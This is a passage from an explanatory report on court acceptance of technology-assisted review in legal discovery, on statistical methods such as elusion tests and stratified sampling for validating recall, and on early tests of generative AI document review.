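The plaintiffs asked the district judge to overturn these rulings, arguing first that Rule 26(g) required MSL's lawyers to certify that the production was "complete." Peck replied that they had misread the rule, which requires completeness only for the information that each side must volunteer at the start of a case about the evidence it plans to use. He added that no lawyer using any method could honestly certify that a search of three million emails was complete.

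Their second argument was that Peck had approved the software without testing its reliability. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, judges must keep unreliable expert testimony from the jury. Peck answered that both govern evidence at trial. Whether a jury may see an email depends on the email itself, not on how someone found it.

This reading of the rule is sensible, but it meant that TAR did not have to pass the test federal courts apply to scientific evidence. The vendors who explained the software at Peck's hearings did not testify under oath, although the plaintiffs never asked them to.

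The plaintiffs' last and strongest argument was that MSL would check a sample of the discard set, but nobody had decided how many relevant documents the sample could contain before the review failed. If 1% of the sample, or 24 documents, turned out to be relevant, that would suggest nearly 30,000 relevant documents in a discard set of almost three million. The plaintiffs accused Peck of "kicking the can down the road." He replied that he couldn't set a limit without knowing what MSL would find and at what cost. One crucial email in the sample might mean retraining the software, while several that added nothing new might not matter.

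District Judge Andrew Carter rejected the objections in April 2012. According to eDiscoveryLaw's *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*, he applied a highly deferential standard that let him overturn Peck only for clear error or a ruling contrary to law. He found it "speculative" to call the method unreliable before anyone had used it. If it failed, he wrote, the court would not prevent the plaintiffs from getting relevant information.

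### From one case to "black letter law"

Peck had said that a case would be slightly harder to decide if the requesting party opposed TAR altogether, and that he would ask what method that party proposed instead. In the same week as Carter's ruling, a Virginia court allowed TAR over such an objection in *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, where the producing party reported the 81% recall mentioned earlier.

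In 2014, the US Tax Court considered another contested case, *Dynamo Holdings v. Commissioner*, in which the Internal Revenue Service called TAR an "unproven technology." The court disagreed. It also doubted that it should decide between human and computer review, since it would not tell a party whether a paralegal or a senior attorney should read paper documents. If the IRS had grounds to think the production was incomplete, it could return to court and ask for more documents.

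Switching to technology-assisted review (TAR) was harder when a party had already agreed to another method. In two separate cases in 2014, Bridgestone and the insurer Progressive wanted to switch to TAR after agreeing to use keywords and manual review. A Tennessee court let Bridgestone switch, but a Nevada court held Progressive to its agreement, even though the judge thought TAR was far more accurate.

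In March 2015, Peck (2015) wrote in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al* that it was "black letter law", meaning no longer in serious dispute, that courts will permit a producing party to use TAR. He cited *Dynamo Holdings*, *Global Aerospace* and seven other decisions. All nine came from trial-level courts, whose rulings don't bind other courts, and at least two only recorded what the parties had agreed. The two mining companies in *Rio Tinto* had also agreed on their protocol, which Peck found "somewhat vague and generic." He wrote an opinion mainly because so many lawyers were interested in the subject.

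The description was bold for 2015, but it has proved accurate. The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023), which covers decisions through 2022, found that courts generally accept TAR and that disputes have shifted to how parties use it.

### Refusing to force TAR on a party

In *Hyles v. City of New York et al*, Peck (2016) had to decide whether a court could make a party use TAR. Pauline Hyles, a Black employee of the city's finance department, alleged that the city had demoted her, cut her pay and replaced her with a white man. The city planned to search its files by keyword. Her lawyers consulted a vendor and asked the city to use TAR instead.

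Requesting parties had tried before to make the other side use TAR, but in the cases Peck knew of, the producing party had already spent over a million dollars on its own method. New York had spent little or nothing. The city objected to the price of TAR, and faster review would not save it outside legal fees because its own salaried staff would read the documents. It also doubted that the two sides could agree on training documents.

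Peck agreed with Hyles that TAR was generally cheaper, more efficient and better than keyword search, and he would have liked the city to use it. But when it came to forcing the city to do so, his answer was "a decisive 'NO.'" He relied on the Sedona Conference's sixth principle, under which the responding party is best placed to choose how to search its own files. The city's search had to produce reasonable and proportional results, but it didn't have to use the best tool. If Hyles could later show that the production was deficient, the city might have to search again. Peck added that TAR might one day be so common that refusing to use it would be unreasonable, but that this was not yet the case.

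A Delaware judge had been less restrained in 2012, when he told both sides in a dispute over the Hooters restaurant chain to use TAR or explain why not, although neither had asked for it. He later let the plaintiff proceed without TAR because the plaintiff had few documents. *Hyles* is closer to the usual approach. The Sedona Conference reports that most courts won't impose TAR on an unwilling party and defer to the producing party's choice of method unless it is unreasonable or leaves gaps in the production.

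Sedona Principle 6 therefore protects a party's choice between TAR and keywords, regardless of which method finds more relevant documents. It has made TAR easy to adopt, but applying it does not mean a court has found the software accurate.

### Ireland, England and Australia

The first contested case outside the United States came from the collapse of Anglo Irish Bank. The plaintiffs alleged a conspiracy to take €455 million of the bank's assets, and wanted to use TAR on about 680,000 documents. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Irish court endorses use of predictive coding for disclosure* (2015), the defendants insisted that people read every document containing the keywords, and argued that TAR was incompatible with the duty to disclose. In *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation Ltd and Others v Quinn and Others*, Fullam (2015) approved TAR on March 3, the day after Peck's *Rio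 Tinto* opinion. A&L Goodbody's *Technology Assisted Review in e-Discovery Endorsed by the Irish Court of Appeal* reports that Ireland's Court of Appeal later agreed.

England followed in February 2016. In *Pyrrho v. MWB*, the parties started with 17.6 million documents, reduced them to 3.1 million, and agreed to use TAR if the court approved. There was no English case on the subject, so the judge, Paul Matthews, looked to *Da Silva Moore* and the Irish decision. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Predictive coding in the disclosure process* lists ten factors that he found in favor of TAR. He found none of any weight against it, but as Tabatabai points out in *Pyrrho*, he was approving an agreed plan that no one opposed.

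Three months later, the High Court approved TAR against one party's wishes in *Brown v. BCA Trading*, according to Mondaq's *Acceptance of predictive coding in the UK continues to grow*. Later in 2016, the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, also accepted TAR in *McConnell Dowell v. Santam*, a construction company's dispute with an insurer.

### Generative AI in *Gormsen v. Meta*

Like Hyles, Liza Lovdahl Gormsen wanted the other side to consider newer technology. In *Dr Liza Lovdahl Gormsen v Meta Platforms, Inc. and Others* (2025), in the UK Competition Appeal Tribunal, she is suing Meta for about £3 billion on behalf of some 46.6 million Facebook users over its use of data about what they did elsewhere online. When Meta said that her requests for documents were disproportionate, she replied that AI could make the review much cheaper.

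Her expert, Gary Foster, described a process using Relativity's aiR, in which a large language model scores each document from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (very relevant). People would read every document scored 3 or 4 and any the tool had failed to process. They would use continuous active learning on the borderline documents, scored 2, and stop when few relevant ones seemed to remain. Documents scored 1 would get only a limited quality check.

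Meta preferred continuous active learning for the whole review. Its expert said aiR could process only about 250,000 documents per run and that splitting the collection would add time and cost. Its solicitor called an approach led by generative AI "experimental" and knew of no English case in which such a tool had replaced first-pass reviewers.

The tribunal found Meta's plan workable and declined to require any particular tool. It took Meta's concern about scale seriously, but said that AI is not "experimental" when it supplements and assists human review as Foster described. The AI's role is larger than that description may suggest, because Foster's process is a filtered review in which people would presumably never read most of the documents that the model scored as irrelevant.

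The tribunal partly agreed with Gormsen on cost. It said that cheaper review can make a broader request proportionate, but that some documents are unsuitable for AI and the process still takes a lot of money and people.

It left the choice of technology to a "Designated Solicitor" at Meta's law firm, who would take personal responsibility for the whole exercise and preferably not work on the rest of the case. This person should have a written protocol for the team, keep logs of who reviewed what, and look into large differences between reviewers. The Designated Solicitor and a representative of Meta must both sign a statement verifying the disclosure. These requirements apply however Meta conducts the search, so someone is still accountable if the software fails.

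Mills notes in *The Use of AI in Disclosure* that the ruling does not bind the High Court. In June 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California went further in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, letting a language model make the final decisions on responsiveness. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes that the order cited none of Peck's three opinions.

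### A small circle of judges and studies

A few judges who already knew the subject contributed a lot to the acceptance of machine review. John Facciola and Paul Grimm, two other US magistrate judges, had criticized lawyers' keyword searches in 2008, and Peck cited both. Peck had also endorsed the Sedona Conference's call for lawyers to cooperate in discovery. In England, Matthews and Hodge Malek, who chaired the tribunal in *Gormsen*, were co-authors of a leading textbook on disclosure.

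These judges also relied on one another and on the same research. *Technology-Assisted Review* (Burns and Morton, 2014) reports that at least eight judicial decisions had cited Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article. Matthews cited Peck and the Irish court, and in *Hyles* Peck then cited the Irish and English cases as a sign that approval had become international. The approvals in three countries were therefore not independent findings that the software worked.

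Agreement between the parties and the cost of the alternatives also helped persuade courts to accept machine review. The Sedona Conference found that cooperation was a major factor in the earliest approvals. A judge has little reason to closely examine a method that both sides accept. A party that objects has to propose something better, and manually reviewing three million emails at $5 each would cost $15 million.

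### Approval without a standard

Critics can fairly say that courts approved TAR before anyone had agreed how good its results needed to be, as the *Da Silva Moore* plaintiffs did at the time. Carter and the Tax Court postponed that question until there was a production to judge, and Peck did the same for keyword search in *Hyles*. These courts decided that a party may use a method without deciding that any particular production was adequate, so a party that cites *Da Silva Moore* to defend poor recall is relying on something Peck never decided.

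It was reasonable to wait, because a fixed recall target makes little sense before anyone knows how many responsive documents exist, how much they matter to the case and how much it would cost to find more. The weakness of waiting is that someone has to raise the question later. Under Sedona Principle 7, which Peck cited in *Hyles*, the requesting party must show that the search was inadequate, but it normally sees only the documents the search found. The *Da Silva Moore* plaintiffs would at least see a sample of the discard set. Peck ordered nothing similar for Hyles, whose opponent was using a method he considered worse.

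### The double standard

That contrast supports the opposite criticism, that courts and opponents expected more of TAR than of manual review. In *Technology-Assisted Review*, Bauer argues that producing parties have faced pressure to hand over the irrelevant documents they used to train the software, although the federal rules limit discovery to relevant material. Some of those documents may contain medical details or other private information. Lawyers who read every document or search by keyword don't normally have to show anyone what they rejected. Their signature under Rule 26(g) and the threat of sanctions have been enough. Bauer sees no reason to treat TAR differently, because its mistakes also begin with human judgments.

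Peck took the same view in *Rio Tinto*, writing that it was "inappropriate to hold TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review." He warned that parties would otherwise avoid TAR for fear of spending more on arguments in court than they saved on review. New York City refused to use TAR in *Hyles*, partly because it expected trouble over the training documents, which suggests that parties did have this fear. EDRM's *A Case Where TAR Wasn't Required May Be the Best Case* (2022) quotes Peck in 2021 still blaming requesting parties for demanding so much involvement and such complex checks. He had contributed to this himself by praising MSL's openness in *Da Silva Moore* and recommending it to others.

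A mistake in training TAR can affect the whole collection, whereas a first-pass reviewer who misunderstands a request mostly affects their own documents. That is a reason to check TAR more closely, but other methods should be tested too, given how many responsive documents professional reviewers missed at TREC.

Testing the results of every method in the same way would be fairer. In *Rio Tinto*, Peck suggested estimating recall at the end of a review, looking for gaps in the production and sampling the documents the review had rejected. All three checks work equally well for keyword search and manual review. Bauer objects that estimating recall or sampling the rejected documents would also mean disclosing irrelevant material. But a party can code the sample itself and report only the numbers, if the other side will trust its coding.

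## How can a party show that a review found enough?

A party can have a lawyer code a random sample of documents and use the results to estimate how many responsive documents its review missed. The arithmetic is simple, but the estimate depends heavily on which set of documents the sample is drawn from, and many court disputes over validation have been about that choice.

### What a random sample can tell

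In a simple random sample, every document has the same chance of selection. Suppose a lawyer codes 1,000 documents drawn this way and finds 100 responsive. The best estimate of richness is 10%. Another 1,000 documents would have given a slightly different figure, so the party should also report a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation between samples. Here the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 12%. If the party repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true richness.

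The usual formula for the sample size is *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*², where *p* is the percentage the party expects to find, *e* is the margin of error it will accept, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. People who don't know what to expect use a *p* of 50%, because it gives the largest sample. The formula then gives 385 documents for a margin of five points and about 2,400 for two points, as in *Da Silva Moore*.

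To estimate recall to within five points, a party needs a random sample that contains 385 responsive documents, because recall is a share of the responsive documents. Ahmadia and colleagues call it a common misconception that 385 random documents are enough. At 10% richness, the party has to read about 3,850 random documents to find 385 responsive ones. At 1%, it has to read 38,500, nearly as many as the 40,000 that MSL had wanted to read in its entire review. A party that expects recall of about 80% can use that figure in the sample-size formula, which lowers the requirement to 246 responsive documents, but at 1% richness it still has to read 24,600 documents.

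Grossman and Cormack complain that lawyers hide the uncertainty in recall estimates when they describe a sample by its margin of error. "A margin of error of ±2% at a 95% confidence level" usually means only that they sampled 2,400 documents at random, and the margin for recall is several times wider.

Most parties must therefore accept a wide interval. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a collection of 500,000 documents has a richness of about 2%, or 10,000 responsive documents. The review marks 8,500 documents as responsive, and a lawyer finds 10 responsive documents in a sample of 1,500 from the rest. That suggests the review missed 3,290 responsive documents and achieved 67% recall, but the interval for recall runs from 41% to 83%. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the 10,000 as a known number when that figure also came from a sample.

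A stratified sample can help show that a review found enough. The party divides the collection into groups and samples each one separately, so it can take more documents from the groups that matter most and then scale the results up to the whole collection. Ahmadia and colleagues think a simple random sample of everything reviewed is enough for most cases and easier to explain.

### How 90% recall can turn out to be 69%

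A cheaper option is an elusion test, which samples only the documents that the software discarded. The discarded documents are the right place to start. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that checking the documents a search selected, no matter how many are checked, can't put any useful limit on how many relevant documents it missed.

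In a hypothetical collection of 1,000,000 documents, software passes 100,000 to first-pass reviewers and discards the other 900,000 unread. The reviewers code 40,500 as responsive, and the party produces them. A lawyer then codes a random sample of 2,400 discarded documents and finds 12 responsive. Elusion is 12/2,400, or 0.5%, which suggests that the software missed about 4,500 responsive documents. Recall appears to be 40,500/(40,500 + 4,500), or 90%.

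Because the sample contains only 12 responsive documents, the true elusion could plausibly be from about 0.26% to 0.87%. At those rates, the review would have missed between 2,300 and 7,900 responsive documents, and its recall would be roughly 84% to 95%.

But the reviewers also read and rejected 59,500 documents. Suppose that 13,500 of those were responsive:

| | Documents | Actually responsive |
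|---|---|---|
| Produced | 40,500 | 40,500 |
| Read and rejected | 59,500 | 13,500 |
| Discarded unread | 900,000 | 4,500 |
| Whole collection | 1,000,000 | 58,500 |

True recall is 40,500/58,500, or 69%. The software selected 92% of the responsive documents, and the reviewers recognized 75% of those, higher than the 66% and 70% reported for the Mallinckrodt and *Global Aerospace* reviews.

A sample from the 900,000 can't reveal the reviewers' mistakes, because none of the 13,500 documents is in that group. The confidence interval doesn't account for those mistakes either, since it covers only chance variation in that sample. A larger sample would have narrowed the interval, but the estimate would still have been wrong.

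The simplest fix is to sample everything the party did not produce, including the documents that reviewers rejected. A sample of 2,400 from all 959,500 unproduced documents would contain about 45 responsive documents instead of 12, and estimated recall would drop to about 69%. The two estimates can differ widely in practice. In a 2026 review, recall was 100% according to the review's own check but 64% according to a full sample.

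### Elusion tests in court

In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), an antitrust and racketeering case over the price of a drug, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois had to decide whether a party using keywords must run an elusion test. Both sides had agreed to search by keyword. The plaintiffs wanted Mallinckrodt to run the test by checking a random sample of the documents that contained none of the keywords. Mallinckrodt proposed instead that the parties discuss more keywords if the plaintiffs "reasonably" believed that some category of documents was missing.

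Under Mallinckrodt's proposal, the plaintiffs would have had to use the documents they had to work out what was missing. Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston ordered the test. He wrote that sampling the discards was already part of TAR and that nobody had given him a reason why it couldn't follow a keyword search. Mallinckrodt said the test would be expensive but offered no evidence. The sample would be about 2,400 documents, which would cost about $12,000 to read at MSL's estimate of $5 each. A California court had been less demanding in 2014, in *Independent Living Center v. City of Los Angeles*. According to the Sedona Conference, it held that a requesting party that wanted validation would have to share the cost.

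Johnston's order covers only documents without keywords, so, like the example above, it misses reviewers' mistakes. Like Peck in *Da Silva Moore*, Johnston didn't say how many responsive documents would be too many. If the sample contained any, Mallinckrodt had to produce them, and the parties would discuss what to do next.

It is risky to judge whether a review found enough from the elusion rate alone. If only 1% of a collection is relevant, a review that finds nothing has an elusion rate of just 1%. A 2012 article cited in *City of Rockford* treats an elusion rate under 5% as "certainly" a reasonable result, because 95% of the discarded documents were irrelevant. In the example of 1,000,000 documents, 5% elusion would mean 45,000 missed documents, more than the 40,500 that the review found.

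Even when a sample contains no responsive documents, the review may have missed many. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend the "rule of three", under which a party that finds no responsive documents in a random sample of *n* can be 95% confident that elusion is at most about 3/*n*. With a clean sample of 300, elusion could still be 1%, or 9,000 documents out of 900,000. To show that fewer than 1,000 were missing, the party would need a clean sample of about 2,700. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no valid test can do this with far fewer documents, even if it selects each one based on the results so far.

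The patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* shows what can go wrong. In 2023, Philip Favro, a special master whom the court had appointed to deal with discovery disputes, had to decide whether Deal Genius had searched its emails well enough. The company had redone its production and handed over 54 documents. It then sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents it had set aside, which included those its reviewers had rejected, and found two that were responsive, an elusion rate of 0.08%.

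O2COOL then asked for another search, for documents that mentioned a neck fan and either of two named people. It found 28 documents, all relevant. O2COOL asked for a further search without the word "neck," which found 18 more, or 50 with their attachments and related messages. Deal Genius refused to read them. Favro ordered it to do so and wrote that the 0.08% "may therefore be 'misleading.'" He doubted the test partly because none of the 28 documents had been in the sample.

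The order was sensible, but that reason for it was weak. A random sample of 2,397 from 590,706 documents would contain, on average, 0.1 of any particular 28, so their absence proves nothing. The sample did point to a serious problem, though. Two responsive documents in 2,397 suggest about 490 in the whole discard set, with an interval from about 60 to 1,800. That production contained 54 documents, so missing 490 would mean recall of around 10%, and missing even 60 would mean recall of less than half. Deal Genius had produced other documents at other times, so its overall recall may have been much better. Still, comparing the estimate with the size of the production would have given anyone a reason to keep looking.

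### Sampling every part of the process

A better test samples each part of the process. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, set out one of the best-known versions in an order for a large price-fixing case against chicken producers. Maura Grossman was the special master in that case, and the order carries her name as well as the judge's. Once a party believes that it has found substantially all of the responsive documents, it must do the following:

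1. Divide the documents into those the review found responsive, those a reviewer coded as not responsive, and those the software excluded unread.
2. Draw 500 documents at random from the first group, 500 from the second and 2,000 from the third.
3. Mix the 3,000 together, with nothing to show which group a document came from or how anyone had coded it.
4. Have a lawyer who knows the case code all of them.
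5. Scale up the number of responsive documents in each sample to the size of its group.
6. Divide the responsive documents in the first group by the total for all three.

In the example, the lawyer would find that all 500 documents sampled from the production are responsive, as are about 113 of the 500 sampled from those the reviewers rejected and about 10 of the 2,000 sampled from those nobody read. Scaled up to the full collection, these counts give 40,500 responsive documents found, about 13,450 wrongly rejected and 4,500 never read, so estimated recall is 69%, with an interval of roughly 64% to 74%. A simple random sample of 3,000 would give a wider interval, about 62% to 76%, and would include only about 180 documents that the reviewers rejected. The stratified sample therefore also makes it easier to see that the reviewers, not the software, missed most of the responsive documents that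 were not found.

Sampling the produced documents can also change the recall estimate. If the lawyer agreed with only 450 of those 500, the number of relevant documents found would fall to 36,450 and estimated recall to 67%.

The blind coding in steps 3 and 4 makes it harder for the party to overstate its recall. A lawyer who knew that a document came from the discards would have a motive to call it irrelevant, since each responsive document found there lowers recall. Without that knowledge, a lawyer who defines relevance strictly will apply the same definition to the produced documents. But Gilbert allowed the coding lawyer to have worked on the original review, so any misunderstanding of the case may carry over into the test.

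Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second pass. After coding the sample blind, the lawyers see where they disagreed with the review and may change their coding, logging every change. This can correct real mistakes, but the lawyers may also persuade themselves to drop disagreements that the test is meant to count, so the report should also give the figure from the first pass.

The protocol applies to both manual review and TAR. When people have read every document, there is no unread group to sample, so the party takes 2,500 documents from those that reviewers rejected. In 2023 the court in *BCBSM v. Walgreen* also gave the parties a validation worksheet for estimating how many responsive documents a review had found and missed, and how much those documents mattered.

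The protocol's main gap is that it measures recall only within the collection that remains after keywords and other filters. The order assumes that someone has already established that this collection is adequate. In the example, if keywords had already removed 30% of the responsive documents, true recall would be 48%, but the protocol would still give 69%. Gilbert separately addressed part of this problem by letting the requesting party propose a few custodians whose email would go into TAR without keyword filtering.

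Grossman and Cormack later criticized this kind of omission. If keywords find 70% of the responsive documents, the software selects 80% of those, and reviewers recognize 75% of the ones it selects, recall for the whole process is 42%, although a party that tested only the software would report 80%.

### Which stages count?

How to show that a review found enough was the central issue for James Francis, the special master in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*, a case about an alleged conspiracy to limit the supply of chemicals used in polyurethane foam. Francis was a retired magistrate judge who had helped revise the EDRM/Duke Law guidelines. The defendants planned to filter their files by keyword, then use TAR, and to estimate recall by sampling only the documents left unread after TAR. According to the Sedona Conference, Francis wrote in August 2021 that calculating recall for the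 TAR stage alone would be "plainly unreasonable" unless the parties had agreed to it.

eDiscovery Today's *Special Master Recommends That Defendants Ordered to Resume TAR Process* (2022) reports that Francis recommended denying both sides' motions rather than imposing the plaintiffs' plan, and that the defendants then offered to test the keyword and TAR stages together. New York Law Journal (2022) praised him for not adopting one side's method just because the other's had flaws. When the plaintiffs tried again to have their keywords used, Francis told them that the "ship has sailed." Sidley's *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation* explains that the defendants could keep their own keywords as long as they validated the process from end to end.

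The "end to end" estimate of recall still did not account for responsive documents that the reviewers saw but failed to recognize. By October 2022 the defendants were reporting recall of 74% to 89% for keywords and TAR together, and Francis found this reasonable. He did not make them re-check a sample of the documents their reviewers had already read, though he accepted that omitting this check might make recall look higher. If those reviewers recognized 75% of the responsive documents they saw, as in the example, true recall was about 59% to 69%.

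Parties still argue about which documents a validation test should cover. Ahmadia and colleagues report that in *In re Insulin Pricing Litigation* (2025), both sides accepted that the TAR process needed validation but disagreed on this point. A party's claim of 80% recall means little unless the party also states which set of documents the recall was measured on.

### When to stop reading

Most stopping rules for continuous active learning rely on the falling share of responsive documents in each new batch. In *Jim Hawk Truck-Trailers v. Crossroad Trailer Sales* (2022), a federal court in South Dakota decided that more review would be disproportionate. The Sedona Conference notes that the only measure of the search's success the court considered was how many of the last 2,000 documents were relevant.

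A party can use this figure to estimate the cost of finding the next responsive document. If 10% of the latest batch is responsive, reviewers read ten documents to find one, at a cost of $50 if each document costs $5 to review. In *Diisocyanates*, some defendants stopped while their last batches were still 19% and 15% relevant. Francis thought that was too early, especially since keywords had already removed so many documents. He told them to continue at least until relevance fell to 10% and the new documents were no longer valuable enough to justify the work.

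A falling rate doesn't prove that few responsive documents are left, because the software may only have run out of the kind it recognizes. In Blair and Maron's lawsuit, the "air truck" memos could still have been near the bottom of the ranking. Ahmadia and colleagues therefore advise sampling the low-ranked documents from time to time, and say that good products mix some random documents into the reviewers' queue.

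Sampling repeatedly until a test passes makes a party more likely to pass by luck. Suppose that true recall is 72%, the target is 75%, and each test uses a new sample containing 385 responsive documents. A single test has about a 10% chance of showing 75% or more. If the party tests up to five times and stops at the first passing result, its chance of passing is about 40%, even if the reviewers find nothing new between tests. The estimate it then reports will be too high, because true recall is still 72%.

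TAR 1.0 has a similar weakness. If a team keeps checking the control set to decide whether to train the software further, the set stops being an independent test. Ahmadia and colleagues say teams commonly draw a fresh sample for the final check.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari solve the problem by requiring the party to fix both the selection of documents and the rule for passing before anyone looks at the test results. The party can still compare several cut-offs if it names them in advance. They also describe an earlier stopping rule by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, designed for screening scientific studies. Under that rule, reviewers calculate how likely a sample would be to contain so few relevant documents if recall were below the target, and they stop only if that probability is low.

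Litigation rarely follows such a strict plan. When a review fails its test, the sensible response is to fix the problem and test again, as *Broiler Chicken* and Ahmadia and colleagues recommend. A party that does this should draw a new sample for each test and report the failed tests along with the one it passed.

### Should there be a recall target?

With a fixed target, both sides would at least know when the review is over. The parties in *Diisocyanates* described 70% to 80% recall as generally acceptable, and the *Broiler Chicken* order calls an estimate in that range "consistent with" an adequate review. In *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems*, the defendant's first TAR review reached 68.5% recall, and the plaintiff insisted on 75% to 85%. The defendant agreed to 80% and reached about 85%. The plaintiff then demanded a second look at 1,850 leftover documents that might be responsive. The court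 refused because it found 85% reasonable and thought the plaintiff was effectively asking for 100%. The agreed figure helped end the argument, but only after the defendant had spent $600,000 on a collection in which 3.3% of the documents were responsive, or about $56 for each responsive document.

Courts have mostly avoided setting numerical targets. Ahmadia and colleagues report that in 2024 a California court ordered Uber to disclose its recall and richness but didn't specify a percentage for either. They advise parties not to commit to a percentage before the review, because a large patent case may justify a more thorough search than a routine employment dispute. Peck declined to set a limit in *Da Silva Moore* for much the same reason. The advice also suits software vendors and producing parties, who avoid the risk of missing a stated target.

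A party can also meet a recall target while burdening the other side with irrelevant documents. In *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a defendant reported 85% recall and 58% precision one business day before its production was due. The parties' protocol required it to hand over the results of its validation sample. From those results, the plaintiffs calculated 97.4% recall and 16.7% precision, and the defendant admitted its mistake. At the precision first reported, every 100 responsive documents would have come with about 72 irrelevant ones, but they came with about 500. Even with 70 attorneys reading the production, the plaintiffs couldn't meet their deadline, and the court extended it. The plaintiffs could find the error only because they had the sample results, but what a party must share is itself disputed.

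Grossman and Cormack's more basic objection is that scientists developed recall to compare search methods under the same conditions, not to decide when a particular search should end. They compare recall to the cure rate of an antibiotic, which helps a doctor choose a drug but can't be measured in one patient. Even an exact recall figure would not show whether further reading would find enough new documents to be worth the cost, which is what proportionality depends on. They would rather have courts ask whether the party used a method that researchers have tested and followed the tested procedure.

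This would favor methods with published research behind them, including Grossman and Cormack's own. It would also be hard to do in court. In *Kleen Products*, a 2012 case they cite, the judge held two days of hearings and 11 conferences about search methods, then essentially told the parties to work it out for themselves. A good method can also fail because someone leaves out a folder or sets the wrong cut-off, so the result still needs checking, just as doctors check whether a patient has recovered after treatment. Grossman and Cormack accept that a sample may reveal a major failure, even if it can't guarantee success. That is a good reason to require a sample, though not to argue over whether recall was 74% or 76%.

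Recall also counts every responsive document equally, so a review with 90% recall may have missed the one email that decides the case. Both the *Broiler Chicken* order and Francis therefore treated the content of the missed documents as relevant, along with the recall percentage. In *Diisocyanates*, the missed documents were mostly similar to ones the defendants had already found, which counted in the defendants' favor. But a sample of a few thousand documents will almost never contain a one-of-a-kind document, and Francis acknowledged that recall is of limited use in judging a search for such rare documents.

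## How does generative AI review documents, and how well?

In generative AI review, a large language model labels each document according to written instructions, and nobody has to code examples to train it. Law firms already write similar instructions for first-pass reviewers. These protocols explain the case and what makes a document responsive, and they can run to dozens of pages. Turning a protocol into a prompt takes little extra work, but the team still has to test how well the model follows it.

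### From protocol to prompt

The procedure that Ahmadia and colleagues recommend for tools such as Relativity's aiR goes roughly like this:

1. A lawyer who knows the case writes the criteria for responsiveness and adds background on the people, companies and unusual terms involved. In a case about a failed pump, the criteria might include any message about the failure but exclude routine orders for spare parts.
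2. The model labels a small, varied sample, and people compare its labels with their own.
3. The lawyer rewrites the prompt to correct the mistakes and tries it on another small sample.
4. Someone other than the prompt's author codes a random sample of about 1,000 documents, and the team uses it to estimate recall and precision.
5. If the estimates are good enough, the software sends the model every document in the collection, one at a time, together with the prompt. The model returns a category, a short reason and citations to the passages that support it.

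*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* gives an example of steps 2 and 3. Robert Keeling, Ray Mangum, Amy Hanke and Alyssa Ogden of Redgrave LLP, a US law firm that specializes in discovery and other information law, wrote it for the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026). They ran aiR on 50 documents from a client's closed case. It disagreed with the original reviewers on six, and the lawyers who settled the disagreements sided with aiR on five. But aiR had also called eight unresponsive documents borderline, because it treated certain industry terms as signs of responsiveness in themselves. The team revised the prompt to tell it not to. On the next 50 documents there were ten disagreements. This time a single keyword was misleading the model, so the team revised the prompt again.

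This procedure lets a party test the instructions before it pays for the full review. In TAR 1.0, people must first code hundreds or thousands of training documents, and in CAL nobody knows how well the review has worked until it is nearly over. A language model can also apply criteria about what a document means, whereas the classifiers described earlier score it only by the words it contains.

Because aiR reviews one document at a time, it can't use an email to interpret the attachment. The version that the Redgrave team tested also ignored dates and other metadata, and it couldn't process documents with too little or too much text, which made up about 6% of the collection.

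Generative AI's results can change even when the prompt stays the same. Ahmadia and colleagues describe the variation between runs as minor, and write that a model set to always give its most likely answer is more consistent than a team of people. The Redgrave team saw some variation when aiR failed to process 26 documents and a second run processed ten of them. A new version of the underlying model could change the results more, so Ahmadia and colleagues advise testing again whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of documents changes.

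They also warn that a model's stated reason may not reflect how it reached its label. Reading the reasons can expose a misunderstood instruction, but a team still needs a random sample to find out how often the labels are wrong. TAR needs the same test, and in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* the court treated aiR as a form of TAR, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026).

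### The first tests

Omrani, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Bar*, reported the first test of this approach in a live lawsuit. The eleven researchers came from Relativity and the consultancy Redgrave Data, and three of them later co-wrote the article by Ahmadia and colleagues. They put the senior attorneys' original protocol into a prompt for GPT-4 and did not adjust it after seeing the results. They instructed the model to cite passages that suggested responsiveness, give arguments for and against responsiveness, and score the document from 1 to 4.

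The senior attorneys coded 547 documents, and their coding served as the standard. Measured against it, GPT-4 had 96% recall and 60% precision, while the first-pass reviewers had 55% recall and 91% precision.

GPT-4's recall is less impressive than it looks, because the study's counts imply that it marked about 72% of the collection as responsive when only about 45% was. Marking 72% of the documents at random would have given 72% recall and 45% precision. GPT-4 clearly did better, but it also marked about half of the unresponsive documents. The attorneys who set the standard could see GPT-4's output and the reviewers' decisions as they coded, so the standard wasn't blind. Estimated recall fell to 89% with the newer GPT-4 Turbo. Some of that drop may be sampling error, but it shows why a change of model calls for a new test.

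Grossman, Cormack and the information scholar Jason Baron responded in *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?* (National Law Review, 2024). They objected that Omrani and colleagues had not compared GPT-4 with an established TAR method and had used a collection with an unusually high proportion of relevant documents. They also noted that slightly different prompts can produce very different answers. The three wanted to see language models tested on many requests and collections, as at TREC, before lawyers relied on them.

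Some tests could not have measured how well generative AI reviews documents. HaystackID's *Tuning GenAI Based Systems to Enhance Doc Review* (2025) describes a trial that ran aiR on about 30,000 documents and treated an earlier human review as the correct answer. When aiR avoided a mistake the reviewers had made, the trial therefore counted that as an error by aiR.

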